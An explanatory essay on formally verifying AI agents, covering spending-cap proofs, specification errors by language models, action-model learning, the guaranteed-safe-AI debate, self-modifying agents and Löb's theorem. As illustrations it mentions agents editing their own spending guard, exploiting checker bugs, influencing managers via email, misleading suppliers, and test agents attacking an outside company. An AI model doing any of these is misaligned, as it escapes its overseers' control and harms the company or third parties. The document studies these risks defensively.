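To keep the cap, APPROVE must set aside twice the amount of each invoice, so its guard becomes $s+2\,\mathrm{sum}(P)+\mathrm{sum}(R)+2v\le 100$. Neither PAY nor REPEAT changes $s+2\,\mathrm{sum}(P)+\mathrm{sum}(R)$, so this total stays at or below 100, and so does $s$. When the bank's confirmation arrives, the software can release the money still set aside by removing $v$ from $R$.

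The drawback is that an agent with a budget of 100 can approve at most 50 at the start. If the tool might retry any number of times, the agent can't safely approve any positive amount.

The other repair changes how payments work so that they match the model. The tool attaches a unique reference to each payment, and the bank ignores a second request with the same reference. REPEAT then can't happen, and the original proof applies. But the proof now depends on a claim about the bank's software, which someone has to test or the bank has to promise.

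It is hard to know when the list of effects is complete. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents in an environment it had assumed was closed, and the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A proof that relied on the same assumption would have given no protection.

### When the rules do not mean what their authors meant

A model can describe every tool correctly and still be checked against the wrong safety property. This risk is growing because companies now use language models to translate written requirements into formal ones.

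Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, measured how often language models make mistakes when translating written requirements into linear temporal logic, a notation for conditions on sequences of states, with operators such as "always" and "until". They had six models translate each of 15 requirements from real software documents five times. They then judged all 450 formulas by hand and found that about a quarter were wrong.

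One requirement allowed a manual override except under two named conditions. Only 17% of its translations were correct, and four of the six models got it wrong on all five attempts. A typical wrong formula meant "if neither condition is active, the override is permitted". This does not restrict the override when a condition is active, so a system that always permits the override satisfies it. The correct formula is the converse, "if the override is permitted, then neither condition is active".

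A company could easily make the same mistake when writing "managers may release payments, except during an audit" as a formula. A verifier would then correctly prove that the agent satisfies the formula, even though managers could still release payments during an audit. Newcomb and Ochoa marked 23 formulas as ones that can be true while the requirement is violated.

Other measurements vary widely. Dantas and colleagues cite results from Planetarium, a benchmark for translating task descriptions into a planning language. On it, GPT-4o's output was syntactically valid 96.1% of the time but usually had the wrong meaning. *LTLGuard* (2026) tested small models that a company could run on its own computers, with and without tools that constrain the syntax and supply relevant examples.

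| Source | Translator | Correct in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Dantas and colleagues, citing Planetarium | GPT-4o | 24.8% |
| Dantas and colleagues, citing Planetarium | Best fine-tuned model | 34.2% |
| *LTLGuard* | Mistral-7B, alone | 7.1% |
| *LTLGuard* | Mistral-7B, best with tools | 40.0% |
| *LTLGuard* | Mistral-Nemo-12B, alone | 31.4% |
| *LTLGuard* | Mistral-Nemo-12B, best with tools | 67.1% |
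| Newcomb and Ochoa | GPT-5 mini | 63% |
| Newcomb and Ochoa | GPT-5.2 | 83% |

The tasks differ, so the table is not a fair ranking of the models, and newer models would probably do better. But even 83% is low for a rule that will serve as the definition of safety in a proof.

Errors that make a rule too strict are easier to find. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a language model turn the written rules of a simulated airline and a simulated shop into checks on tool calls. Of the checks it proposed, 29 of 79 for the airline and 7 of 53 for the shop could not work as written. For example, "authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools that authenticate users. A much larger model made fewer such mistakes, but 6 of its 91 proposed checks still depended on an argument that the tool doesn't have.

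Simple software can catch these faults by comparing each rule with the tools' descriptions. Yu and colleagues also replayed recorded runs to find rules that block legitimate work, and found one that blocked 95.9% of calls to one tool in successful runs. Neither check detects rules that are too weak. In a later test, an attacker got a calendar entry written because one generated condition was weaker than the clause it came from.

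*ToolGuardian* (2026), another system of written rules for tool calls, acknowledges this limit and describes its rules as a specification, not a proof that they are complete. It recommends scenarios written by independent people, and mutation tests, in which someone deliberately damages a rule to see whether the tests detect the damage. Soteria's researchers relied on people to review each specification, and that review missed some errors too.

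### Looking for hazards before writing rules

Doshi and colleagues propose a procedure that could reduce both the missing effects and the badly stated rules. They adapt System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that engineers use in aviation to find accidents caused by interactions between working parts. For their calendar agent, it goes roughly as follows:

1. List everyone the agent affects, including the other people at a meeting.
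2. List what each of them values, and turn each value into a loss. The user values privacy, so a loss is that private information gets out.
3. Work out which behaviour of the whole system could cause each loss, such as an email that includes the reason for a change.
4. Write a requirement against that behaviour, and then a formal rule about data or the order of tool calls.

For the payments agent, one of the losses would be "the company loses money". Someone asking how the agent, tool and bank could together cause that loss might well think of a repeated request, which someone reading only the tool's description might miss because each part does its job correctly.

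The resulting rules can forbid a flow of data, allow it, require the user's confirmation or require a later action. One rule, for example, requires the agent to email every participant after it moves a meeting. A monitor that only blocks calls can't enforce that rule.

Doshi and colleagues had tested very little of their proposal when they published it in January 2026. Their evidence was the Alloy search, which can't find an effect that the researchers left out of their model. They reported no experiment on whether STPA finds more hazards than an ordinary review, and they had only planned the software to enforce the rules on real tool calls. They recommend the approach only for agents with a narrow task, because precise requirements are hard to write for a general-purpose agent.

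### Learning a tool's rules from its logs

An algorithm can work out what a tool does from records of its use, instead of relying on people to describe it. It produces an action model, which lists the preconditions each action needs to work and the effects it has.

Written rules can agree with every record and still be wrong about what a tool does. *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* (2021) gives the simple example of a model with all the right effects and no preconditions. This model is consistent with every log of successful actions, but it predicts that a payment will work when the account is empty.

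Stern and Juba (2017), in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, avoid this by learning the most cautious model that fits the logs. Treat a state as a set of facts such as "invoice = open". For each logged use of action $a$, let $s$ be the state before and $s'$ the state after. Then

$$\mathrm{pre}(a)\ \subseteq\ \bigcap s\qquad\text{and}\qquad \bigcup\,(s'\setminus s)\ \subseteq\ \mathrm{eff}(a),$$

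where the intersection and union run over all logged uses of $a$. A true precondition must have held every time the action worked, and any fact that became true must be an effect. The algorithm takes the whole intersection as the precondition and only the observed changes as the effects.

Suppose every logged payment was made on a weekday for an open, undisputed invoice from an approved supplier. The learned precondition includes all four facts, although the bank accepts payments on any day. After one successful payment on a Sunday, the learner removes the weekday condition.

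Stern and Juba prove that the learned model is safe, meaning that whenever it permits an action, the action works in reality and leads to exactly the predicted state.

1. The learned precondition contains every true one. If it holds, the true precondition also holds, so the action works.
2. Every learned effect is real, so the only possible error is a missing one. Suppose the payment tool also clears any dispute on the invoice, but the logs contain only undisputed invoices. Nobody has seen this effect. But "undisputed" was then true before every logged payment, so it is part of the learned precondition. The model permits a payment only when there is no dispute to clear, and the missing effect makes no difference.

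The guarantee is one-sided, because the model may refuse actions that would have worked. With no logs, it permits nothing. More logs never affect safety, but they reduce these refusals. With $|A|$ actions, $|\mathcal X|$ variables and at most $d$ values for each variable, it is enough to have

$$m\ \ge\ \frac{2\ln d\ |A|}{\epsilon}\left(|\mathcal X|+\log_2\frac{2|A|}{\delta}\right)$$

logged runs. With confidence $1-\delta$, the planner then fails on at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of new tasks from the same source. For ten actions, 20 variables with three values each, and $\epsilon=\delta=0.05$, that is about 12,600 runs.

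If a guard allows a tool call only when the learned precondition holds, the call has exactly the effect described in the model. This is another way to meet the condition for applying a proof about the model to the real world.

However, the theorem assumes that the logs record every relevant fact and that an action always has the same result in the same state. The repeated payment violates the second assumption. The algorithm would learn from a thousand logged payments without a timeout that the account falls by $v$ once. Recording whether the network was working before each call would not help, because the network can fail during the call.

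Numeric values such as payment amounts need a further assumption. *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* (2023) assumes that the true preconditions are linear inequalities that must all hold. The permitted points then form a convex set, so any point between successful ones is also permitted. If payments of $200 and $9,000 worked in otherwise identical states, a $5,000 payment would work too, but the logs don't show whether a $9,500 payment would. The assumption would be false for a bank that accepted small and large payments but refused medium ones.

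*Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (2024) also constructs models with the opposite guarantee. If a plan exists for the real system, such a model contains one, but it may also contain plans that fail. These models are useful for checking whether a task could be possible, but not for deciding what an agent may do.

For language-model agents, *SecureGARD* (Xiong, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose preconditions and effects from verified training runs. The software accepts a proposal if it is logically consistent with the existing rules and passes tests on held-out tasks. No attack succeeded on any of three benchmarks. But held-out tests can miss a precondition that rarely matters, whereas Stern and Juba's method includes every true precondition automatically.

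"Safe" in these theorems means only that an action works as predicted. If the logs contain successful payments to a fraudster, the algorithm correctly learns that such payments work.

### Harms outside the tool calls

Some harms cannot be expressed as conditions on tool calls. Suppose the accounts agent is allowed to email suppliers, and it misleads one into accepting a payment six months late. The call is an ordinary email to a permitted address. Whether the text misleads depends on what the supplier knows and believes, which is not in the model's state.

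One attack in Yu and colleagues' tests aimed only to change what the agent told its user, so there was no tool call to block. Tether has the same limit when the harm is in the content of a permitted file.

The company could forbid all emails, or allow only fixed templates. Either rule is easy to enforce and would block the misleading email, but it would also block most useful ones.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

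Some researchers want proofs that also cover harms in the open world. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) proposed a framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's outputs affect the world, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may bound the probability instead of establishing certainty. They argue that testing can't give enough assurance for very capable systems, which will meet situations that no tester tried.

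Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably Safe Systems* that a proof would constrain an AI system even when people no longer could. However intelligent the system is, it can't do what is mathematically impossible. People wouldn't have to understand the proof, because an AI could find it and a small program could check it. This is the idea behind proof-carrying code, which they extend to hardware that runs only code with a valid proof.

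Dickson (2024) objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs are about symbols, and that the hard part is connecting those symbols to physical things. This requires modelling how the world changes and measuring its present state accurately, which correspond to the two conditions for carrying over an invariant. For the threats that worry people most, such as an engineered virus, nobody has a model of the human body that could show whether a given DNA sequence is harmless. An AI that excelled at proofs would not remove this obstacle, because the missing knowledge is biological.

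One reply is that the world model need not be exact. The research programme that Dalrymple started aims to support models that include uncertainty, even uncertainty that nobody can put a probability on. This works well for the spending cap, where adding REPEAT only halved the initial budget, but badly for the virus. If a model allows for everything we don't know about human biology, almost any new sequence could be harmful, so the verifier could approve almost none of them.

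I think a better reply would be to change the property being proved. A laboratory can prove that its software sends the DNA machine only sequences from an approved list, and that proof requires no model of the body. The approved list of suppliers works the same way. But people have to decide what goes on the list, and the proof does not show whether they chose correctly.

Dantas and colleagues conclude that the main limit on verifying agents is the difficulty of getting correct specifications, not the power of the verifiers. This objection is stronger than Dickson's in one respect, because it applies even to agents that only use software. Ammann largely accepts the point in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of the same research programme. As AI systems take over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, so the programme also funds tools that help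 people write and audit them.

Ammann also proposes monitoring whether observations still fit the world model. This partly answers Dickson's objection, because an agent could stop when the model turns out to be wrong. But the first sign of the payments agent's missing rule might be a bank statement showing two payments, in which case monitoring can prevent a third payment but not the second.

### ARIA's change of direction

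Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), has been something of a practical test of the dispute. Dalrymple was its first director. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build support for deploying powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that checks those guarantees.

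In late 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI systems. In an interview the month the decision became public, ARIA (2025) explained that many of the necessary abilities seemed likely to arrive soon without its help. It moved the £18 million for that work into tools for modelling and proof. In January 2026, Storyboard18's *World running out of time for AI safety* (2026) reported Dalrymple's view that a complete guarantee of reliability may not arrive in time, and that the most realistic course is to control and reduce the harms.

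Ammann, who has since replaced Dalrymple as director, writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become "less likely". A gatekeeper protects people only from systems that developers put behind it. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, rapid progress has disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity, with £22 million for eight projects to prove that widely used software and hardware is secure. One aim is to contain AI agents. Proofs are more promising here because a program's behaviour is much easier to model than a supplier's or a patient's. Ammann points to an earlier American programme in which verified components, such as the seL4 operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a helicopter.

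ARIA has dropped its planned second call for projects on physical systems, but the existing projects will run to completion. One project team has interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical supply chain and built mathematical models of how the chain works. The programme is due to end in late 2027. ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the politics of gatekeepers. It doesn't cite a failed attempt at a proof, so the change doesn't refute the 2024 framework. But the programme will now test the framework mostly on software, where Dickson's objections are weakest.

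## Agents whose rules change after the proof

A proof covers the agent as it was when somebody wrote the proof. But companies retrain models, connect new tools and edit permissions, and some agents now rewrite their own code. These changes affect different parts of the argument:

| Change | Effect on the proof |
|---|---|
| Someone retrains the model | A proof for every policy still holds, but a lemma about the old weights may be false of the new ones |
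| The agent gets a new tool | The induction needs another case |
| The company changes the cap during a run | The new proof has to start from the present state |
| The agent can edit its own guard | The proof loses the assumption that the guard stays in place |

### Retraining

Retraining doesn't affect a spending cap that a guard enforces. But a proof like the one for the dosing network covers only one set of weights, so a verifier has to check the new weights.

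The old proof can speed up this check. Branch and bound produces a tree of cases, and *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) starts from a modified version of that tree instead of a single case. It also considers which splits worked well the first time. *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) adapts Marabou, the verifier that checked the dosing network, to use the old proof in a similar way. The adapted verifier was faster in most cases when the weights had not changed much. Both methods require the network to keep its structure, and the new network may still fail the check.

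*Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) describes a way to avoid some checks. The verifier gives each weight a range and proves the property for every network within those ranges. A new proof is needed only when retraining moves a weight out of its range.

For example, suppose a toy dosing policy gives $w(20-c)$ mg at concentration $c$, where $w$ is its only weight. With the made-up constants used earlier, this is safe for any $w$ from 0 to about 64.5. If training produces $w=50$, a verifier could prove that every $w$ from 40 to 60 is safe, which would cover later retraining that moves $w$ to 58. It couldn't prove this for 30 to 70, because 70 is unsafe. In a real network, wider ranges also make the computed limits looser, so the proof can fail even if every network in the range is safe.

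None of this helps with a large language model, since there is no proof about its weights to reuse.

### New tools

A new tool usually adds a rule to the operational semantics, as URGENT did. Before the agent may use the tool, somebody has to prove that the new rule preserves the invariant $I$. The existing cases of the proof remain valid because they concern other rules. The agent can receive the tool during a run, since the current state already satisfies $I$ and the induction can continue from there.

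Some agents make their own tools. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its tools while solving a software problem. A tool that only calls existing tools, such as a script that approves ten invoices in a row, adds no rule because every change still goes through APPROVE or PAY. If a tool can reach the bank in some other way, it adds a rule, and software has to block it until the new case has a proof.

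A tool can also pass this check and still defeat the purpose of the cap. Suppose the company gives the accounts agent a credit card, and $k$ is the amount spent on it. Card payments don't change $s$ or $P$, so they preserve $J$. But the agent can now spend 100 from the bank account and any amount on the card. The company has to restate the invariant to limit $s+k+\mathrm{sum}(P)$ and recheck the old cases. APPROVE fails the new check until its guard also counts $k$.

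Changing the cap can invalidate the first line of the proof instead. Suppose the company lowers the cap to 80 while the agent is in state $(60,\{30\})$. The agent has already committed 90, so the software must cancel the approved payment before the new cap takes effect.

### Agents that can edit their own guard

Suppose the agent can write to the file that contains its spending limit. The limit is then part of the state. If we call it $L$, APPROVE's guard becomes $s+\mathrm{sum}(P)+v\le L$, and there is another rule:

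$$\frac{}{(s,\ P,\ L)\longrightarrow(s,\ P,\ L')}\ \text{EDIT}$$

The agent can set $L$ to 1,000 and approve a payment of 900. Tether's theorems rule this out by assuming that nothing can alter or bypass the monitor.

Some edits can be allowed. If EDIT requires $L'\le 100$, the agent can lower its limit and raise it again, but the $100,000 cap still holds. Comparing two numbers is enough to check this kind of edit. But if the agent can replace the guard's code, software has to establish what the new code does, which usually requires a proof.

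*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes a design in which a person, a search program or a language model may propose a change to a running system, but must supply a proof with it, as in proof-carrying code. A small trusted gate checks the proof.

Amin's main example is an interpreter for a Lisp-style language, where each change must be a conservative extension, which roughly means that programs that already worked must keep the same results. Lean accepts a change that lets a number act as a function that multiplies its arguments, so `(2 3 4)` gives 24 and `(+ 1 2)` still gives 3. The gate rejects a change that doubles every numerical result, because no valid proof can accompany it.

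The condition that the gate enforces can also change, but only through a second gate above it, whose condition can change only through a third, and so on. A lasting bound depends on something at the top that the agent can't change, however many levels a company builds.

### Induction over generations

We can treat an agent that rewrites itself as a series of agents $A_0, A_1, A_2,\ldots$, each of which hands control to the next. Define two properties of an agent $A$:

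- $C(A)$: if $A$ takes over in a state with property $I$, every state has property $I$ while $A$ is in control.
- $D(A)$: $A$ hands over control only through a fixed checker, which admits a successor $B$ only with a valid proof of $C(B)$ and $D(B)$.

If the starting state has property $I$, the first agent has both $C$ and $D$, and the checker accepts only proofs of true statements, then every state in every generation has property $I$.

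1. $A_0$ has $C$ and $D$ by assumption, and it starts in a state with property $I$.
2. Suppose the same is true of $A_n$. By $C(A_n)$, the state still has property $I$ when $A_n$ hands over.
3. By $D(A_n)$, the checker has accepted a proof that $A_{n+1}$ has $C$ and $D$. The proof is correct, so $A_{n+1}$ has both properties and starts in a state with property $I$.

$D$ has the same role as the stronger invariant in the payments proof. If the checker required only $C$, then $A_1$ could respect the cap but hand over to an unchecked $A_2$. The old agent also has to stop when the new one starts, because two agents that each stay under the cap can together exceed it.

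### Gödel machines

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) presents a program that starts with an ordinary problem-solving routine and a proof searcher, and may rewrite any part of itself, including the proof searcher. Its axioms describe the hardware, the initial program, what is known about the environment, and a utility function, typically the expected total of future rewards.

The searcher generates pairs consisting of a possible rewrite and a proof. It continues until it finds a proof of what Schmidhuber calls the target theorem:

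$$u(\text{rewrite now})\ >\ u(\text{leave the program as it is}).$$

The machine then carries out the rewrite. Leaving the program unchanged would mean continuing the search and perhaps finding a better rewrite later, so a proof of the target theorem also shows that waiting would not be better. Schmidhuber therefore describes the rewrite as globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the available resources.

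The target theorem concerns utility, so a Gödel machine that ran the company's accounts might rewrite itself to exceed a spending cap if the rewrite had a higher expected reward.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) also objects that an agent proving things about its environment has to assume some prior probabilities, so its proofs are no more reliable than statistical calculations from the same assumptions. This objection is good against proofs about expected reward but weaker against the proof of the cap, which needs an accurate list of what the tools can do and no probabilities.

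A Gödel machine also has to ignore every improvement that it cannot prove to be one, even with unlimited computing power. Schmidhuber argues that this should not worry us, because people cannot do much in such cases either. But programmers often improve software without proofs, by making a change and seeing whether it helps.

### Benchmarks in place of proofs

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a self-improving agent that works in this more ordinary way. They argue that without restrictive assumptions, no one can in practice prove that a change to an AI system will be beneficial. For example, a new testing tool might help a coding agent in one setting and confuse it in another, depending on how its language model was trained.

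Their system keeps an archive of coding agents, which starts with one simple agent. In each round:

1. The software picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few children.
2. The parent examines the logs of its own benchmark runs, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code.
3. The software tests the new agent on coding tasks. It adds the agent to the archive if the code compiles and the agent can still edit code.

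After 80 rounds, the success rate had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The underlying language models stayed the same, so the improvement came from changes to the code around them, such as better editing tools. Two simpler versions did worse. In one, the original agent made all the changes, and in the other, each new agent had to build on the latest one.

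A new agent doesn't need a higher score than its parent to enter the archive, because a weak agent may lead to a strong one later. The rule seems to work well for search, but it preserves almost nothing from one generation to the next. Small risks of breaking a spending cap in ways the tests missed would add up over generations. Zhang and colleagues relied on sandboxing and human oversight for safety.

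The argument against proofs is convincing for claims that a change is beneficial, but a bound is a different kind of claim. Developers could require a proof that the new version cannot exceed the cap, and use a benchmark to test whether it performs better. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the proof check could go in the archive-management software, which the agents cannot modify. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), two other systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, make the modification procedure itself editable. A check inside that procedure would offer no lasting protection, because the system could remove it.

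### Löb's theorem

If an agent may rewrite everything, including the checker, it must itself decide whether to trust a successor's reasoning. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013) studies agents that approve building very similar agents, producing a repeating pattern like tiles on a floor. A theorem of mathematical logic is an obstacle to the simplest version of such an agent.

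Let $T$ be a theory, meaning a set of axioms and inference rules, that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Write $T\vdash\varphi$ if $T$ proves the statement $\varphi$. Proofs are finite strings of symbols, which numbers can encode, so there is an arithmetical statement $\Box\varphi$ that means "$T$ proves $\varphi$". Löb's theorem is that

$$\text{if}\quad T\vdash\Box\varphi\to\varphi,\quad\text{then}\quad T\vdash\varphi.$$

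By Löb's theorem, $T$ can prove "if $T$ proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$ is true" only for statements $\varphi$ that it already proves.

The proof uses three facts about $\Box$:

- (a) If $T\vdash\varphi$, then $T\vdash\Box\varphi$.
- (b) $T\vdash\Box(\varphi\to\chi)\to(\Box\varphi\to\Box\chi)$.
- (c) $T\vdash\Box\varphi\to\Box\Box\varphi$.

Gödel's method for constructing self-referential sentences gives a sentence $\psi$ that $T$ proves equivalent to $\Box\psi\to\varphi$. Now assume that $T\vdash\Box\varphi\to\varphi$. Then $T$ proves each of the following:

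1. $\Box\psi\to\Box(\Box\psi\to\varphi)$, from the definition of $\psi$ with (a) and (b).
2. $\Box\psi\to(\Box\Box\psi\to\Box\varphi)$, by (b).
3. $\Box\psi\to\Box\varphi$, because (c) supplies $\Box\Box\psi$.
4. $\Box\psi\to\varphi$, by the assumption.
5. $\psi$, which is equivalent to line 4, and therefore $\Box\psi$, by (a).
6. $\varphi$, from lines 4 and 5.

### Why an agent cannot vouch for its successor

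Suppose $A_0$ and its successor $A_1$ each take an action only when they have a proof in $T$ that it is safe. Let $\mathrm{safe}(b)$ mean that action $b$ keeps the company within its cap. The goal is for $A_0$ to prove that $A_1$ will take only safe actions.

1. From $A_1$'s code, $A_0$ can prove that $A_1$ takes an action only after finding a proof that it is safe. So for every $b$, $T\vdash(A_1\text{ takes }b)\to\Box\,\mathrm{safe}(b)$.
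2. $A_0$ needs to prove that $(A_1\text{ takes }b)\to\mathrm{safe}(b)$ for every $b$.
3. The obvious way to close the gap is to prove $\Box\,\mathrm{safe}(b)\to\mathrm{safe}(b)$ for every $b$.
4. By Löb's theorem, $T$ proves this for a given $b$ only if it proves $\mathrm{safe}(b)$.
5. Some actions are unsafe. Unless $T$ proves false statements, it cannot prove $\mathrm{safe}(b)$ for those actions, so $A_0$ cannot close the gap for every $b$.

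$A_0$ can prove, for example, that paying $150,000 at once is unsafe. To show that $A_1$ won't do it, $A_0$ also has to show that $T$ doesn't prove the payment is safe. If $T$ proved the payment both safe and unsafe, it would be inconsistent. $A_0$ therefore has to prove that $T$ is consistent, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

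If everything $T$ proves is true, $A_1$ will respect the cap, but $A_0$ cannot prove this in $T$.

$A_0$ could try to examine $A_1$'s possible actions one at a time. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, explain why this doesn't work for a more intelligent successor. If the parent could work out in advance what the successor would do in every situation, the successor would not be smarter. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this observation the Vingean principle, after the writer Vernor Vinge. Reasoning about a smarter agent without predicting all its actions is Vingean reflection, the subject of a paper by Fallenstein and Soares that MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduces. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where both worked.)

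### What the ways round it cost

One solution is for the parent to reason in a stronger theory than its successor. Let $T_1$ be $T_0$ with added axioms stating that whatever $T_0$ proves is true, define $T_2$ from $T_1$ in the same way, and so on. An agent that uses $T_5$ can trust a successor that uses $T_4$. But after five generations, the agent uses $T_0$ and has no weaker theory in the series to give its successor. Each generation can also prove less than its parent, whereas self-improvement is supposed to make agents more capable.

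In a related construction, Kumar and Fallenstein built a model of higher-order logic, which several proof assistants use, inside that same logic. MIRI's *New paper* explains that this construction also needs a further axiom.

According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also constructed infinite sequences of agents in which each agent can justify activating the next and none falls below a fixed level of deductive power. *A simple model of the Löbstacle*, a forum post, warns that the strongest such solutions lead to inconsistency and that weaker ones can lead to endless procrastination. An agent that must eventually pay an invoice might prove that its successor will pay it. The successor could prove the same about its own successor, and no agent would ever pay, which would violate a liveness property but not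 the spending cap.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) avoids the theorem by using logics that lack something the theorem's proof requires. For example, the paper's agents do not always know whether they know something. That may be realistic for people, but the usual notion of proof in arithmetic satisfies (a), (b) and (c), so these logics don't help an agent that relies on ordinary mathematical proofs.

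An agent could also settle for a high probability that its successor will behave well. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically. They sketch some basic results for agents that maximise expected utility. Soares and Fallenstein had found probabilities less helpful, because many of the same obstacles also arise in early probabilistic logics. Even if the approach works, the company can no longer be certain that the cap will hold.

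*Paradoxes of rational agency* suggests letting the second agent think but not act. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite. The machine then cannot improve the protected parts, but that is a small loss if they contain only a guard and a checker.

### A fixed checker and one proof at a time

The induction over generations avoids the obstacle because no agent has to prove that every theorem of $T$ is true. The checker examines one finite proof about one successor, just as Lean examined the proofs about Tether's rule set. Both statements it requires are about that successor's code. Proving $D(B)$ only requires showing that $B$ cannot hand over control except through the checker.

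The obstacle would return if the checker required a proof that all of $B$'s later descendants will be safe, because that proof would have to show that whatever the checker accepts in future will be true. The theorem about all generations also uses that fact, but the people relying on the theorem assume it outside the checker's proof system, as anyone who trusts a proof assistant does.

Someone still has to choose the checker and the specification, and keep the agent from changing either. If nobody can change the checker, any bug in it will remain, and an agent that tries thousands of rewrites may well find one that exploits the bug. The specification will also become outdated if nobody can change it. When the company grows, it will want a higher cap, so some manager needs the authority to raise it. The agent may be able to influence that manager through the emails it is allowed to send, and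 no proof about the checker covers this.

It is also unclear how many useful successors could pass. A successor with a new language model and the same guard passes easily, but passing doesn't show whether the new model is better. If a successor can record credit notes, it needs a different guard, and someone has to find a new invariant for that guard.

Soares and Fallenstein argue that existing verification methods could ensure that a military drone obeys certain rules of engagement, but that verifying an AI general that has to run a whole war would be a different problem. The spending cap is like the drone's rules. Proving that each new version of the accounts agent will use good judgement about which invoices to pay is closer to verifying the general.
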